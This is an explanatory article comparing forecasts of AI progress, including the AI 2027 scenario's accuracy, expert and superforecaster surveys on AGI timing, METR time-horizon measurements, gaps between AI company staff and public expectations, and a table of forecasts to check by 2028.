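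Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expected AI to be writing 90% of code by some time between June and September 2025. Redwood Research judged that this hadn't happened, and in May 2026 Anthropic still put its own figure at only "more than 80%". In autumn 2025, Claude was probably writing most of the code that Anthropic kept, but staff reported that it made them only 20–40% faster.

*AI 2027* was also more accurate about measurable progress than about politics and public opinion. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that this progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and by August they put it at 70–90%. According to the AI Futures Project, the scenario's biggest error was about how prominent AI would be in the public's mind, and there was no sign that China had merged its AI projects as the scenario described for mid-2026.

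But forecasters don't always expect effects too soon. If METR's estimates are right, AI's contribution to Anthropic's progress is now five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. A forecaster who underestimated test scores therefore shouldn't just make every other date earlier by the same amount.

### What the surveys found

The best-known late dates come from a panel of AI experts and *superforecasters*, people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports their forecasts, made from 20 April to 11 May 2026, of when most of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence existed. To qualify, a system had to be commercially available and able to outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation,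 for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave this an 80% chance of happening before 2100. Assuming it did, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters gave the same 80% and a median date of 2047.

The 2050 date leaves out the 20% chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. An expert who held all these median views would give AGI a 40% chance of arriving by 2050 and a 50% chance by about 2057.

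The panel also forecast time horizons, which are much easier to check. The experts' median forecast for the longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported an 80% horizon of 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. The experts expected the 80% horizon to reach eight hours by 2030, and the superforecasters expected it to do so by 2028. If the 80% horizon is still about a fifth of the 50% horizon, it reached eight hours in November 2026.

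People who work on AI generally expect faster progress than the public does. In Anthropic's survey, 10,980 US adults and 1,334 Anthropic staff answered mostly the same questions in August, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a summary on a Korean forum.

 

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) reports that 91% of the staff but only 39% of the public expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. More than half of the staff expected AI to be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, compared with 5% of US workers. The two groups largely agreed about what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve.

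Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, and nine were academics. Twenty of the 25 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They disagreed about timing, and the academics were more sceptical about explosive growth.

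In a pilot study, the Forecasting Research Institute and METR (2025) asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters how likely AI progress was to triple in speed before 2029. They defined this as effective compute growing as much in two years as it did in the six years from 2018 to the start of 2024. The two-year period would have to begin by the start of 2027. The median probability was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters.

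The participants then assumed that AI could beat human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median hardly changed, at 20.5%, but the superforecasters' rose to 18%. This suggests that evidence from month-long projects would settle much of their disagreement about speed, though a few different answers could shift the medians of such small groups. Such evidence wouldn't settle their disagreement about the consequences. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each of four extreme outcomes, such as world energy use doubling within a year, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5% for each.

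### Why the answers are decades apart

OpenAI's automated researcher, which it aims to have by March 2028, would do one kind of work under human supervision. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel is instead forecasting AGI, which has to outperform very good professionals in every office job at a limited cost, and most of the panel has to agree that it does.

The panel's milestone also requires the AI to be on sale. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected companies to keep research-capable AI for internal use, and only four expected a public release. AI could therefore automate research inside a company years before the milestone is met.

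Differences between the milestones can't explain the whole gap. The panel's question about time horizons was narrow and used a published measure, yet its experts' forecasts still seem to have been more than three years too late. That is a good reason to suspect that 2050 is also too late, but it doesn't show by how many years, because AI may improve at software much faster than at other office work.

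The choice of participants also affects the results. Field and colleagues invited 182 people and found some of their interviewees by searching for papers on topics such as "intelligence explosion". People who expect rapid progress are more likely to take a job at Anthropic, too. Sacher and colleagues could learn more by asking new employees the same questions before they start work and again a year later. If the employees' expectations rose, working with the technology would probably explain part of the gap.

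Staff at AI companies can see unreleased models and internal results, but they also have money and reputations tied to rapid progress. Outsiders have less information and fewer of these incentives. METR's report gave outsiders some of that information in November, and several well-known forecasters moved their predicted dates earlier. The panel had answered six months before the report, so its next answers will help test how much the lack of information mattered.

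### Forecasts to check by the end of 2028

Some forecasts can be checked soon. For example, respondents to a survey by METR (2026) estimated that AI had multiplied the value of their work by 2 as of March 2026, and they expected that multiple to reach 2.5 by March 2027.

| Date to check | Forecast | What could make it hard to score |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Cotra: a 50% time horizon above 100 hours | METR has few tasks that long and has changed its task set |
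| End of 2026 | Redwood Research: 50% success on easily checked programming tasks that take people years or decades, but 90% success only on tasks of hours or days | Nobody can time people on tasks that long |
| March 2027 | METR's respondents: AI makes their work worth 2.5 times as much | People may overestimate the benefit |
| July 2027 | Anthropic: powerful AI by early 2027 | The best models may be internal |
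| End of 2027 | Lifland and colleagues: a superhuman AI researcher, probably; AI that beats top experts at virtually every task, 35–65% | Developers may deliberately slow down |
| March 2028 | OpenAI: an automated AI researcher | OpenAI may be the only judge |
| End of 2028 | Jack Clark: AI R&D without human involvement, at least 60% | A company may keep people involved even if AI doesn't need them |
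| End of 2028 | METR's pilot: a threefold speedup, 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) | Experts would have to compare very different models |

Since August, the AI Futures Project has forecast what will happen if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a deliberate slowdown caused a forecast to miss its date, the miss would be little evidence of whether the project had been right.

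Clark gives at least a 60% chance that AI R&D will be fully automated by the end of 2028, while Redwood Research gives slightly less than 30%. Even a clear result would only partly show whose judgement to trust. Someone who trusted them equally beforehand should favour Clark by about two to one if full automation happens by then, and Redwood Research by about seven to four if it doesn't.
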